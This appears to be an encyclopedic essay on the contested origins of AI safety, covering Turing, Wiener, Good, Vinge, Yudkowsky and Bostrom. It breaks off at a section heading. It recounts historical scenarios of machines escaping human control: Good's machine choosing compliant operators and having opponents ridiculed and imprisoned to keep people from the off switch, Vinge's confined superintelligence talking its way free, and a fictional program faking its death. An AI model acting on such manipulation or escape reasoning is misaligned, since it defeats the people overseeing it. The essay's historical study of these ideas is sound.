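# The disputed origins of AI safety: mainstream science or fringe subcultures

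## What is in dispute when people ask where AI safety came from?

AI safety is work on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. The phrase covers both the fear that people could lose control of very advanced systems and the reliability of the systems people use now. The field took its present form in the mid-2010s, and governments began founding institutes for it in 2023. People openly disagree about where it came from. Some trace it to the mathematicians who laid the foundations of computing. Others trace it to Oxford philosophers, to futurist clubs in California, or through those clubs to eugenics, the programme of improving the human population by controlling who has children. Politicians, executives and campaigners now cite these histories when they argue about whether to regulate AI.

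Recent accounts of where AI safety came from differ widely. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) states that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford, and Yudkowsky is a self-taught American writer on AI. Both argued that machines far more capable than people could end humanity. In this account, machine-learning researchers then turned the philosophers' worry into a technical agenda in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended. The account mentions nobody earlier than Bostrom.

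Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, starts the history half a century earlier. In an interview for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (September 2026), he answered the charge that AI researchers talk about extinction to push up their companies' share prices. He said that Sam Altman had raised the risk in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that "there were no tech companies in 1951", when Alan Turing predicted that machines would take control. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, also goes back to 1951, calling Turing "the godfather of our field" in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025).

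Roytburg and Miller wanted to explain why two groups of researchers seldom work together, while Russell wanted to show that the warnings are sincere. The dates they give for the origin of AI safety conflict only if they mean the same thing by the term, and it is not obvious that they do.

### Three things the name can mean

One meaning of "AI safety" is the control problem, which is how people can keep machines more capable than themselves doing what people want. Anyone who could imagine such machines could have raised this question. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in 1960, and the statistician I. J. Good did a few years later when he described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid self-improvement.

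"AI safety" can also mean the engineering of reliable systems. Safety engineers for aircraft, chemical plants and software have long identified hazards, estimated how likely each one is, and recommended ways to reduce the total risk. Much technical work on AI is similar and requires no belief in superhuman machines. For example, researchers test whether a model still behaves as intended when its inputs differ from its training data, or build detectors for unusual inputs.

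The name can also refer to a community of particular people, institutes, online forums, conferences and funders. In an often-cited study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call it an "epistemic community", meaning people who share commitments and methods and have overlapping sources of funding. Unlike a question, a community has founders and a founding date.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found researchers switching between definitions in a similar way. When asked, many define AI safety as research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. In practice, many treat it as concerned mainly with catastrophes from future systems, a habit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini think is as old as the phrase. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude Bostrom's arguments because he did not use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini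 want the field to keep to the broad definition, under which research on biased algorithms and invasions of privacy would count as AI safety. Any account of the field's origins would then have to include the people who began that research.

The definition of AI safety affects how the field is measured. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted 69,290 conference papers into classes and put work on the robustness of narrow or deployed models in its own class, separate from safety. But Roytburg and Miller count robustness among the historic concerns of safety researchers. A historian would have to account for engineers under Roytburg and Miller's definition, but would probably spend little time on them under Silva and Oduro's.

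### The movements in the story

Several of the rival accounts run through a set of overlapping movements whose names are easy to confuse.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the movement's main body, the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), in 1998. Extropianism is a libertarian and strongly optimistic form of transhumanism that took shape in California. Max More and Tom Bell launched its magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and the Extropy Institute followed in the early 1990s.

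Singularitarians expect a "singularity", a point at which superhuman intelligence transforms life beyond prediction, and believe that people should work to make it go well. Yudkowsky co-founded their best-known organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Cosmism is much older and goes back to Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian philosopher of the late nineteenth century who wanted humanity to defeat death and spread into space. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a modern version in 2010. Cosmism has no major central organisation.

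The Rationalists are the online community that grew around Yudkowsky's writing, first on the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006 and then on LessWrong, which he launched in 2009. Members try to reason better by studying probability and common errors of judgement. The Center for Applied Rationality has run workshops on this since 2012.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009, asking members to give away a tenth of their income, and their circle chose the name "effective altruism" in 2011. The movement's main organisations are the Centre for Effective Altruism and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial republished in the Hindustan Times,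 describes how a scheme for cost-effective charity blended with the Rationalists, until many adherents came to see stopping AI from wiping out humanity as the urgent task.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Ord and MacAskill named it around 2017, but the ideas draw heavily on the work of Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

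The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat these seven movements as one bundle, which they call TESCREAL after the movements' initials. It is a critics' label that does not refer to any organisation, and few of the people it describes use it for themselves.

Accelerationism is the position that AI should be developed as fast as possible, and its supporters openly oppose most AI safety work. The word has older uses in political theory. The AI version spread online from 2022 as "effective accelerationism", a name that parodies effective altruism, and it too is a loose movement with no central organization.

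### From 1950 to 2026

Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950 and raised the prospect of machines superseding people in a 1951 radio broadcast, as IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* recounts. Wiener's warning appeared in *Science* in 1960 and Good's paper in the middle of that decade. *Extropy* began in 1988, and in 1995 the engineer Nancy Leveson published *Safeware*, a book on how software contributes to accidents. In 2000 the Singularity Institute was founded, and the computer scientist Bill Joy called for moratoria on whole fields of technology in an essay in *Wired*. Bostrom's "existential risk" followed in 2002 and LessWrong in 2009, and his book *Superintelligence* reached a wide audience in 2014. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley the same year, according to *AI that learns from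 humans is picking up our survival instinct*, a Hindustan Times report of his talk at the newspaper's Leadership Summit. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. A second public statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that it can be built safely. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its pace. By that autumn the Pentagon was pledging that the United States would never be "an effective-altruist country".

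### The rival accounts

Most current accounts of AI safety's origins come from people who want to use them to prove something. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) places AI safety within the study of existential risk, which Bostrom helped to found. Torres argues that this study grew directly out of the TESCREAL movements, and concludes that AI safety's traditional goal is a "posthuman" utopia and that its talk of safety misleads the public. Silva and Oduro, who build on Gebru and Torres, trace the ancestry back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. They think this ancestry explains why safety researchers leave racism out of their list of catastrophes.

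A different attack comes from the political right and from parts of the technology business. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, calls EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compares its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells software to the American military, warns that effective altruists want to restrict his readers' access to AI. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is more concerned with who spread the fear of extinction than with who first had it, and he blames the AI industry itself for imposing that story on everyone else.

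Some work supports the engineering account less forcefully. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) combines it with the philosophical account. It traces both AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, the social study of science, and safety engineering, but traces the early work on aligning AI with human intentions to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) similarly cites Bostrom's papers on extinction alongside works on aircraft and pharmaceutical safety. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind have used the methods of safety engineering to argue that researchers who study present harms and those who study extreme risks should work as one field.

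| Account | Its ancestors | Who argues for it | What they use it to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | Turing, Wiener, Good | Russell and Tegmark, in interviews with NDTV and The World | The worry is old, and its first authors had nothing to sell |
| Philosophical | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Roytburg and Miller | Safety and ethics researchers come from different traditions, which helps to explain why they rarely collaborate |
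| Transhumanist | Extropians and the other TESCREAL movements | Torres | The field pursues a posthuman utopia under a reassuring name |
| Eugenic | Eugenicists of the early twentieth century, then the TESCREAL movements | Silva and Oduro, after Gebru and Torres | The neglect of racial harm comes from the field's roots |
| Effective altruist | Utilitarian philosophers, EA and its donors | Sankar | A small ideological group wants to control a technology that belongs to everyone |
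| Industrial | The AI companies | Ball | The public should challenge the extinction story |
| Engineering | Leveson and earlier safety engineers | Weidinger and colleagues, and in part *Studying People to Study AI* | Safety and ethics belong in one discipline |

Some of these can be true together. For instance, Turing could have stated the control problem first, while Extropians and effective altruists built the community that now works on it.

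### What would count as evidence

Tracing a line of descent requires some evidence of contact between the earlier people and the later ones. Citations are the easiest evidence to find and perhaps the easiest to misread. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites both Wiener and Good, which proves little more than awareness of the two papers. In a LessWrong post, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) remarks that he had only ever seen Good's paper cited for a single paragraph. When he read all of it, he found that it opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. People can evidently repeat a quotation for decades without taking much from the work around it. They also date the paper differently, with jefftk giving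 1964, the *International AI Safety Report* 1966, and most writers 1965.

Biography can show that someone studied under a person, joined a society or attended its meetings, but members of a society do not all take the same ideas from it. Letters and mailing list archives are better evidence, because a historian can sometimes follow an idea from one person to another and read the reply. Funding is good evidence for why a view spread, because grants pay salaries and keep institutes open. But the funder may have come to the view late, and from the people it pays.

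Shared staff and joint authorship show who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship rather than citations for this reason, as they considered citations a noisy signal of how researchers receive one another's work. Their data begin in 2020, years after the community formed, so their map cannot show who started it.

Evidence of this kind bears on three relations between an early thinker and a later field. One is causal influence, where the earlier work shaped the later work through reading, teaching, acquaintance or money. For example, Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872) with approval, according to IEEE Spectrum, which is at least a direct sign that he had read a novel about machines displacing people.

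A retrospective canon is a list of ancestors that people draw up once a field exists, whether or not those ancestors influenced it. Muehlhauser (2012) compiled one on LessWrong, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, while he was running the Singularity Institute, and listed Turing under 1951 for expecting machines to take control. A community wiki page, *History of AI Risk Thought*, starts with an essay Butler published in 1863 and continues with the science fiction of Karel Čapek and Isaac Asimov. The home page of the campaign group PauseAI quotes Turing alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stephen Hawking. Such lists may be accurate about who said what and when, but they only show that earlier ideas were similar to later ones, and it is easy to slip into claiming that the earlier ideas influenced the later ones. The undated course notes *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, for example, call Good's idea the "direct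 ancestor" of present thinking about self-improving AI.

Academic historians of the field have to decide how much weight to give such early figures. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, begin with old stories of human hubris and with Turing, but they call most thinking on the subject before the millennium "extremely speculative" and date the start of formal work to the 2000s. Their account treats the question as older than the discipline.

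Independent convergence means that people with no contact reached the same conclusion. The usual example from the history of science is calculus, which most historians believe Newton and Leibniz each worked out alone. But they had exchanged letters, and their followers argued for years over whether Leibniz had learned something from the letters. It is similarly hard to show that a computer scientist arrived at the control problem independently, especially since by the late twentieth century many novels and films had depicted machines taking over.

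## What did Turing, Wiener and Good say about controlling intelligent machines?

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all wrote that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and acknowledged that fiction writers had raised the idea before them. Turing and Wiener named Samuel Butler. In an 1863 essay quoted by Muehlhauser, "Darwin among the Machines", Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that humans would in time become "the inferior race", so he recommended "war to the death" against every machine. He reused the argument in *Erewhon*, whose characters have destroyed their machinery because they feared it. Butler was writing satire in the age of steam, and did not explain how a machine might come to think.

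### Turing's two radio talks

In his 1950 paper, Turing listed objections to the idea of a thinking machine, including that the consequences would be "too dreadful". He thought this too trivial to need an answer, according to *Alan Turing's Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2011). But the objection was about whether machines could think, so in dismissing it he did not say that thinking machines would be harmless.

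Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio lecture on 15 May 1951, the second in a series on automatic calculating machines. The lecture, Turing (1951), *Can Digital Computers Think?*, mainly defends the description of digital computers as brains. Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes its passage on danger. Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans as a species would "feel greatly humbled". He called the prospect remote, though not astronomically so, and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all.

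Turing's prediction that machines would take control comes from a different talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which he gave on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people should expect them to take control in the way Butler had described. IEEE Spectrum joins this prediction to the passage from the May broadcast as though Turing had said both in one speech, which makes him sound more alarmed than he does in either.

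The tone of the second talk is also hard to judge. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article about it, notes that Turing had just been discussing intellectuals who would fear for their jobs. He may have been teasing them. But he gave reasons for expecting machines to take over, though he did not say why they would want control or how people might stop them other than by switching them off.

### Wiener on speed and literal-minded machines

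Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* in May 1960, was a version of a lecture he gave in December 1959 at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. In it he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People who believed this assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

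Wiener's counterexample was checkers. The simplest checkers programs gave fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also analyzed the record of past games, calculated which weights were associated with wins, and used new weights in later games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that such programs escape "the completely effective control" of their makers. A maker could still switch the program off, but could not foresee how it would play.

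Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that this could take longer than the machine needed to finish its task. The machine did not have to be more intelligent than a person for this to happen, only faster. He compared the operator to a driver who reacts too slowly to keep the car from hitting a wall. He also described patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, an operator could have a working off switch but lack the information he needed to know when to use it.

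Speed is only dangerous if the machine is doing the wrong thing. Wiener thought that it often would be, because machines follow instructions as literally as the magic in folk tales grants wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation when his son dies in a factory accident. Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program to maximise productivity. The owner might go bankrupt from making bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

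Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought that armies might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to practise on a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener concluded more generally that people who cannot interrupt a machine should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

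Wiener also made a weaker argument, comparing machines to slaves. Slave owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but he thought nobody could be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and feared that more capable machines would bring Butler's catastrophe closer. Unlike the bottle factory example, this argument requires machines to have something like wishes of their own, and Wiener did not explain where those wishes would come from.

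Wiener proposed few remedies. He wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with what the machines could do, and he rejected the assumption that it is always better to use new powers faster.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned from experience, was defending his own field when he replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, barring malfunctions, produces nothing that has not been put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. Samuel said that anyone who thought otherwise must believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

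Samuel's reply answers Wiener's remarks about slaves and Butler well, but it does not answer his argument about purposes. Wiener's bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener mentioned magic only because genies and talismans grant wishes literally. Samuel even conceded much of what Wiener needed by allowing for "subsidiary intentions", since a program could derive a plan from its programmer's instructions that the programmer never foresaw and would have rejected. Samuel also repeated the claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, which Wiener had already tried to rebut with the example of checkers. When a program beats its author, the author has in some sense "put in" the winning moves, but that does not help him predict them.

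Good (1962) was also losing patience with the cliché that computers do only what people program them to do, writing in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that it had "begun to wear thin". By then, computers had proved elementary theorems, sometimes more neatly than their programmers would have.

Samuel did not change his mind. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments on Wiener in a file dated 1981, he described Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and called the fears "largely unjustified". Two decades without a disaster counted against any expectation of early catastrophe. They were weaker evidence about Wiener's main claim, which concerned machines too fast for people to interrupt and applied only if people built and relied on them. Samuel noted that computers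 had improved far beyond what Wiener expected in 1952, and in another draft of the comments he feared that this improvement would have made Wiener's obsession worse.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good worked with Turing on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. They discussed intelligent machines there, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. Good began his 1962 essay with Turing's 1950 paper. So Turing probably directly influenced Good's thinking about intelligent machines, though this does not show that Good took the idea of an intelligence explosion from him.

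Good was already describing such an "explosion" in a 1959 report for IBM, which Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that it might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a note to the 1962 essay, he also pointed readers to a page in a 1951 statistical journal.

The argument is best known from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes as follows:

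1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

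Good's argument also depended on someone being able to build the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen in the twentieth century. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce people in the usual way. Good replied that for perhaps double the cost, the machine could be ultraintelligent.

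The weakest step is from the third point to the fourth. A machine that designs better than any person can build something that people could not, but it may not be able to build something much better than itself. Even if it can, each improvement could be harder to find than the last, and progress would then slow down instead of exploding. In 1962 Good had considered whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as large businesses and countries can. He also saw that a "selfish" machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling to machine intelligence. If there was one, his main hope for rapid progress was "specially bred men and women". An editor's note at the end of the essay added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial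 intelligence would take a very long time over them.

Good's proviso about docility is circular, because people need the machine's advice to control it but can only trust that advice if the machine is already cooperative. Good evidently knew in 1965 that control was a problem, and he left it to the machine to solve. Many readers never see that he raised it, because popular versions of the quotation, including the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, end before the proviso.

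Good took the matter further in a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser also quotes. Some people had proposed keeping a hand on the power switch, as Turing had imagined in 1951. Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Good's machine thus prevents people from using the switch, while Wiener's operator fails to use it because he does not know that he should. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they do with politicians, and he called for an association to study the question. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

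### Good's change of mind

Barrat's evidence that Good later became a pessimist is a single document, a playful third-person biography that Good wrote in 1998 at the request of the IEEE Computer Society, which was giving him a Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but after Good died in 2009 his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy. In it Good recalled his 1965 claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines, and wrote that he "thinks we are lemmings".

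There are reasons to believe this. Before she went to look for the papers, Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind. The document also contains a sentence about man constructing a "deus ex machina in his own image", which appears in the 1965 paper. But the quotation reaches the public through one writer, Barrat, who has a strong thesis of his own. In a blog review of his book, *Our Final Invention*, Peter (2014) complains that Barrat shows too little curiosity about why experts disagree with him. Barrat is also unreliable on the history. He dates the idea of the intelligence explosion to after 1960, but Good had already described it in 1959. Barrat is unlikely to have invented the passage, but it is only a few sentences from a joking autobiography that Good never published as an argument.

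The change was also smaller than Barrat's "U-turn" suggests. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome almost forty years earlier, and what he changed his mind about was which outcome was likely. In 1962 he had written that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably agree to merge, and he wanted a single machine under United Nations control. By 1998 he expected competition between countries to make control impossible.

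### How much the warnings mattered to each man

For Turing they were marginal. They take up a few sentences in talks whose main purpose was to persuade listeners that machines could think.

Wiener is the opposite case. Soon after the war he began writing and lecturing about the social effects of automatic machines, according to the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. In his autobiography, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes, Wiener described deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers. But his early warnings were mostly about work and war. In an unpublished essay of 1949 he foresaw an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", as the New York Times reporter John Markoff recounted. In 1952, in a passage that Samuel quotes, Wiener still thought the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material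 embodiment of our own stupidities". Control of the machines themselves became a major theme only later, in the *Science* article and in the book *God and Golem, Inc.*

Good comes somewhere in between. He returned to the subject repeatedly from 1959 until 1998, but he was a statistician by profession. Even in the 1965 paper, the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about five of its more than fifty pages. Most of the rest is about how brains work and how to build a machine like one.

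The three men's writings cover some of today's concerns much better than others. Researchers now worry that a system might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Good's scheming machine of 1970 manipulates people, but he did not describe it as feigning obedience. Muehlhauser found an early version of that idea in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program fakes its own death to gain power in secret. Researchers also worry that training could give a system a different goal from the one its trainers meant to reward. Wiener's checkers program learned how to win, but people had fixed what counted as winning. In 1962 Good proposed training a machine like a baby, with positive and negative reinforcement, and wrote that machines needed to be "properly 'motivated'", but he did not say that the training could interfere with the motivation.

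| Present idea | Turing | Wiener | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated goals | No | Yes, his main argument | In part: machines need the right aims, but he did not discuss how a stated aim might go wrong |
| Self-improvement | In part: machines sharpen their wits by conversing | In part: programs learn from past games, with no runaway process | Yes, his main argument |
| Loss of control | Yes, briefly | Yes, through speed and lack of understanding | Yes, in the 1965 proviso and at length in 1970 |
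| Deception | No | No | In part: the machine manipulates its operators and the public |
| Goals learned in training | No | No: the program learns tactics, and people set the goal | No, though he proposed training by reinforcement |
| Place in his work | Marginal | Central | Recurrent, but secondary to statistics |

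## Did the early warnings influence the people who built the field?

Turing, Wiener and Good described parts of the control problem long before anyone worked on it full time. Their influence on the field's founders can be judged by whether the founders cited them while the field was forming, and whether the founders say they read them. Whether the field would have looked different without them is partly guesswork. The most relevant founders are Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who began writing about superhuman AI in the mid-1990s, and Russell, who took up the subject prominently in the 2010s. Only Good has a well-documented connection to any of them from before 2000, and it is an indirect one, through a science-fiction writer.

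### From Good to Vinge

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University, gave a paper in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era will be ended" soon afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

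Vinge quoted Good's 1965 argument, including its condition that the machine be docile. He thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge also attacked the idea behind Good's proviso, that people could safely take advice from the machine. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines physically or binding them with rules, so that people could examine and use their results. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking would take up about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge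 argued that within a few years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

Vinge thought rules would fail because any strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build the unrestricted kind. He also thought laws against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. He believed people could still influence the conditions in which superhuman intelligence began, but admitted that they might not know which way to push.

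Vinge had read Good's argument and disagreed with a particular step in it, but it is harder to show that Good gave him the idea. Vinge's list of sources includes a story he had published in 1966, and he recalled that science-fiction writers kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate from technology. He also quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 remembered John von Neumann talking about an approaching "singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann had only meant ordinary technical progress. His sources do not include Turing or Wiener.

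The best evidence that Good influenced Vinge early on is in one of Vinge's notes. Vinge wanted to cite Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells people to treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He couldn't find where Good had published it, but he clearly remembered hearing about it sometime in the 1960s. So some of Good's thinking had reached Vinge around the time he began writing about intelligent machines, though he may not have read the 1965 paper by then.

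### From Vinge to Yudkowsky

Vinge's influence on Yudkowsky is clearer, because Yudkowsky described it himself. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians' mailing list about reading Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). On page 47 he read that after a certain point human history would reach "a kind of singularity" and the world would pass beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

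Yudkowsky wrote that he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" a few months after the reading. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced the essay on the same list on 18 November 1996, so he did the reading that year or shortly before, while still a teenager. He gave the page and paragraph, and admitted that he "got large chunks of it wrong" in the essay, which he would hardly have added to flatter himself. These details make his account more credible, though people do tidy up the stories of their own conversions.

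The story also shows the limits of Vinge's influence. Yudkowsky had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about people who hoped to freeze the dead and move minds into computers, and he already wanted to live as an upload and explore the galaxy. Vinge gave a new direction to a boy who already held transhumanist views.

Little of this came from Good directly. Yudkowsky credited a sentence about the limits of prediction in Vinge's story collection, not the 1993 essay in which Vinge quotes Good. His announcement promised to bring home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", which is Vinge's theme more than Good's. The essay's argument for a runaway was mostly about speed. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the computers are doing the work, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The mathematician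 Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985. Good's machines improve because they get better at design, whether or not they also get faster.

Vinge's essay mentioned extinction, but Yudkowsky did not at first take it as a warning. The advice he drew from it in 1996 was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He first took from Vinge the expectation of an intelligence explosion, and only later came to regard AI as a danger and worry about controlling it.

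The 1993 essay became important to Yudkowsky in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited him and 33 others to comment on it. The discussion ended up on the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky thought that Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, had underestimated how different an AI would be from a person. This disagreement prompted Yudkowsky to start the draft that grew into his first long work on designing an AI.

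Yudkowsky then wrote *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length attempt to work out how to design an AI that would stay benevolent. He sent a version to the Extropians for comment, saying he was circulating it "in the community first", and formally launched it on 15 June 2001. It carried praise from Drexler, whose plan for confining superhuman machines Vinge had attacked eight years earlier.

The documents therefore connect Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, to the Extropians' mailing list through Vinge's talk at a NASA-sponsored meeting. The scientific and transhumanist accounts of AI safety's origins both include this connection, but they disagree about which end of it was the beginning. Vinge's essay, also called *Technological Singularity*, circulated among both scientists and transhumanists. The roboticist Hans Moravec had a copy on his Carnegie Mellon web pages, and in 2013 More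 and Natasha Vita-More reprinted the essay, which includes Good's argument, in their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

This evidence has a gap because the early archive of the Extropians' list, which began in 1991, is not public. When Muehlhauser collected the surviving posts in 2012, he believed that everything before 1998 was private, but the programmer Wei Dai then noticed that the archive also held posts from 1996 and 1997. Members may have discussed Good, Wiener or Turing in the first five years without leaving any public record.

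### Bostrom's other ancestors

Bostrom joined the Extropians' list in the mid-1990s, and his early work shares some of its interests. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) wrote that strong nanotechnology, if feasible, would make "superhuman artificial intelligence" possible, along with uploaded minds and perhaps the revival of people in cryonic suspension. He also asked whether a superintelligence could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against manipulation, a question close to Vinge's about the prisoner in the house.

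But Bostrom was already interested in human extinction for reasons unrelated to machines. One of his main examples was the Doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and the first ball drawn from one of them is number 7. The ball almost certainly came from the urn with ten. Now suppose a person is roughly the sixty-billionth human ever born. Carter and Leslie argued that this rank is much more likely if only 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will, so people should raise their estimate of the chance that humanity will end soon. Bostrom had once thought the argument was flawed but was no longer sure.

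So at least one founder could have come to study extinction through academic philosophy, without the influence of Turing, Wiener or Good. In a note, Bostrom considered whether superhumanly intelligent computers should count as humanity's successors, in which case being replaced by them might not be a doomsday.

### When the founders turned to Good

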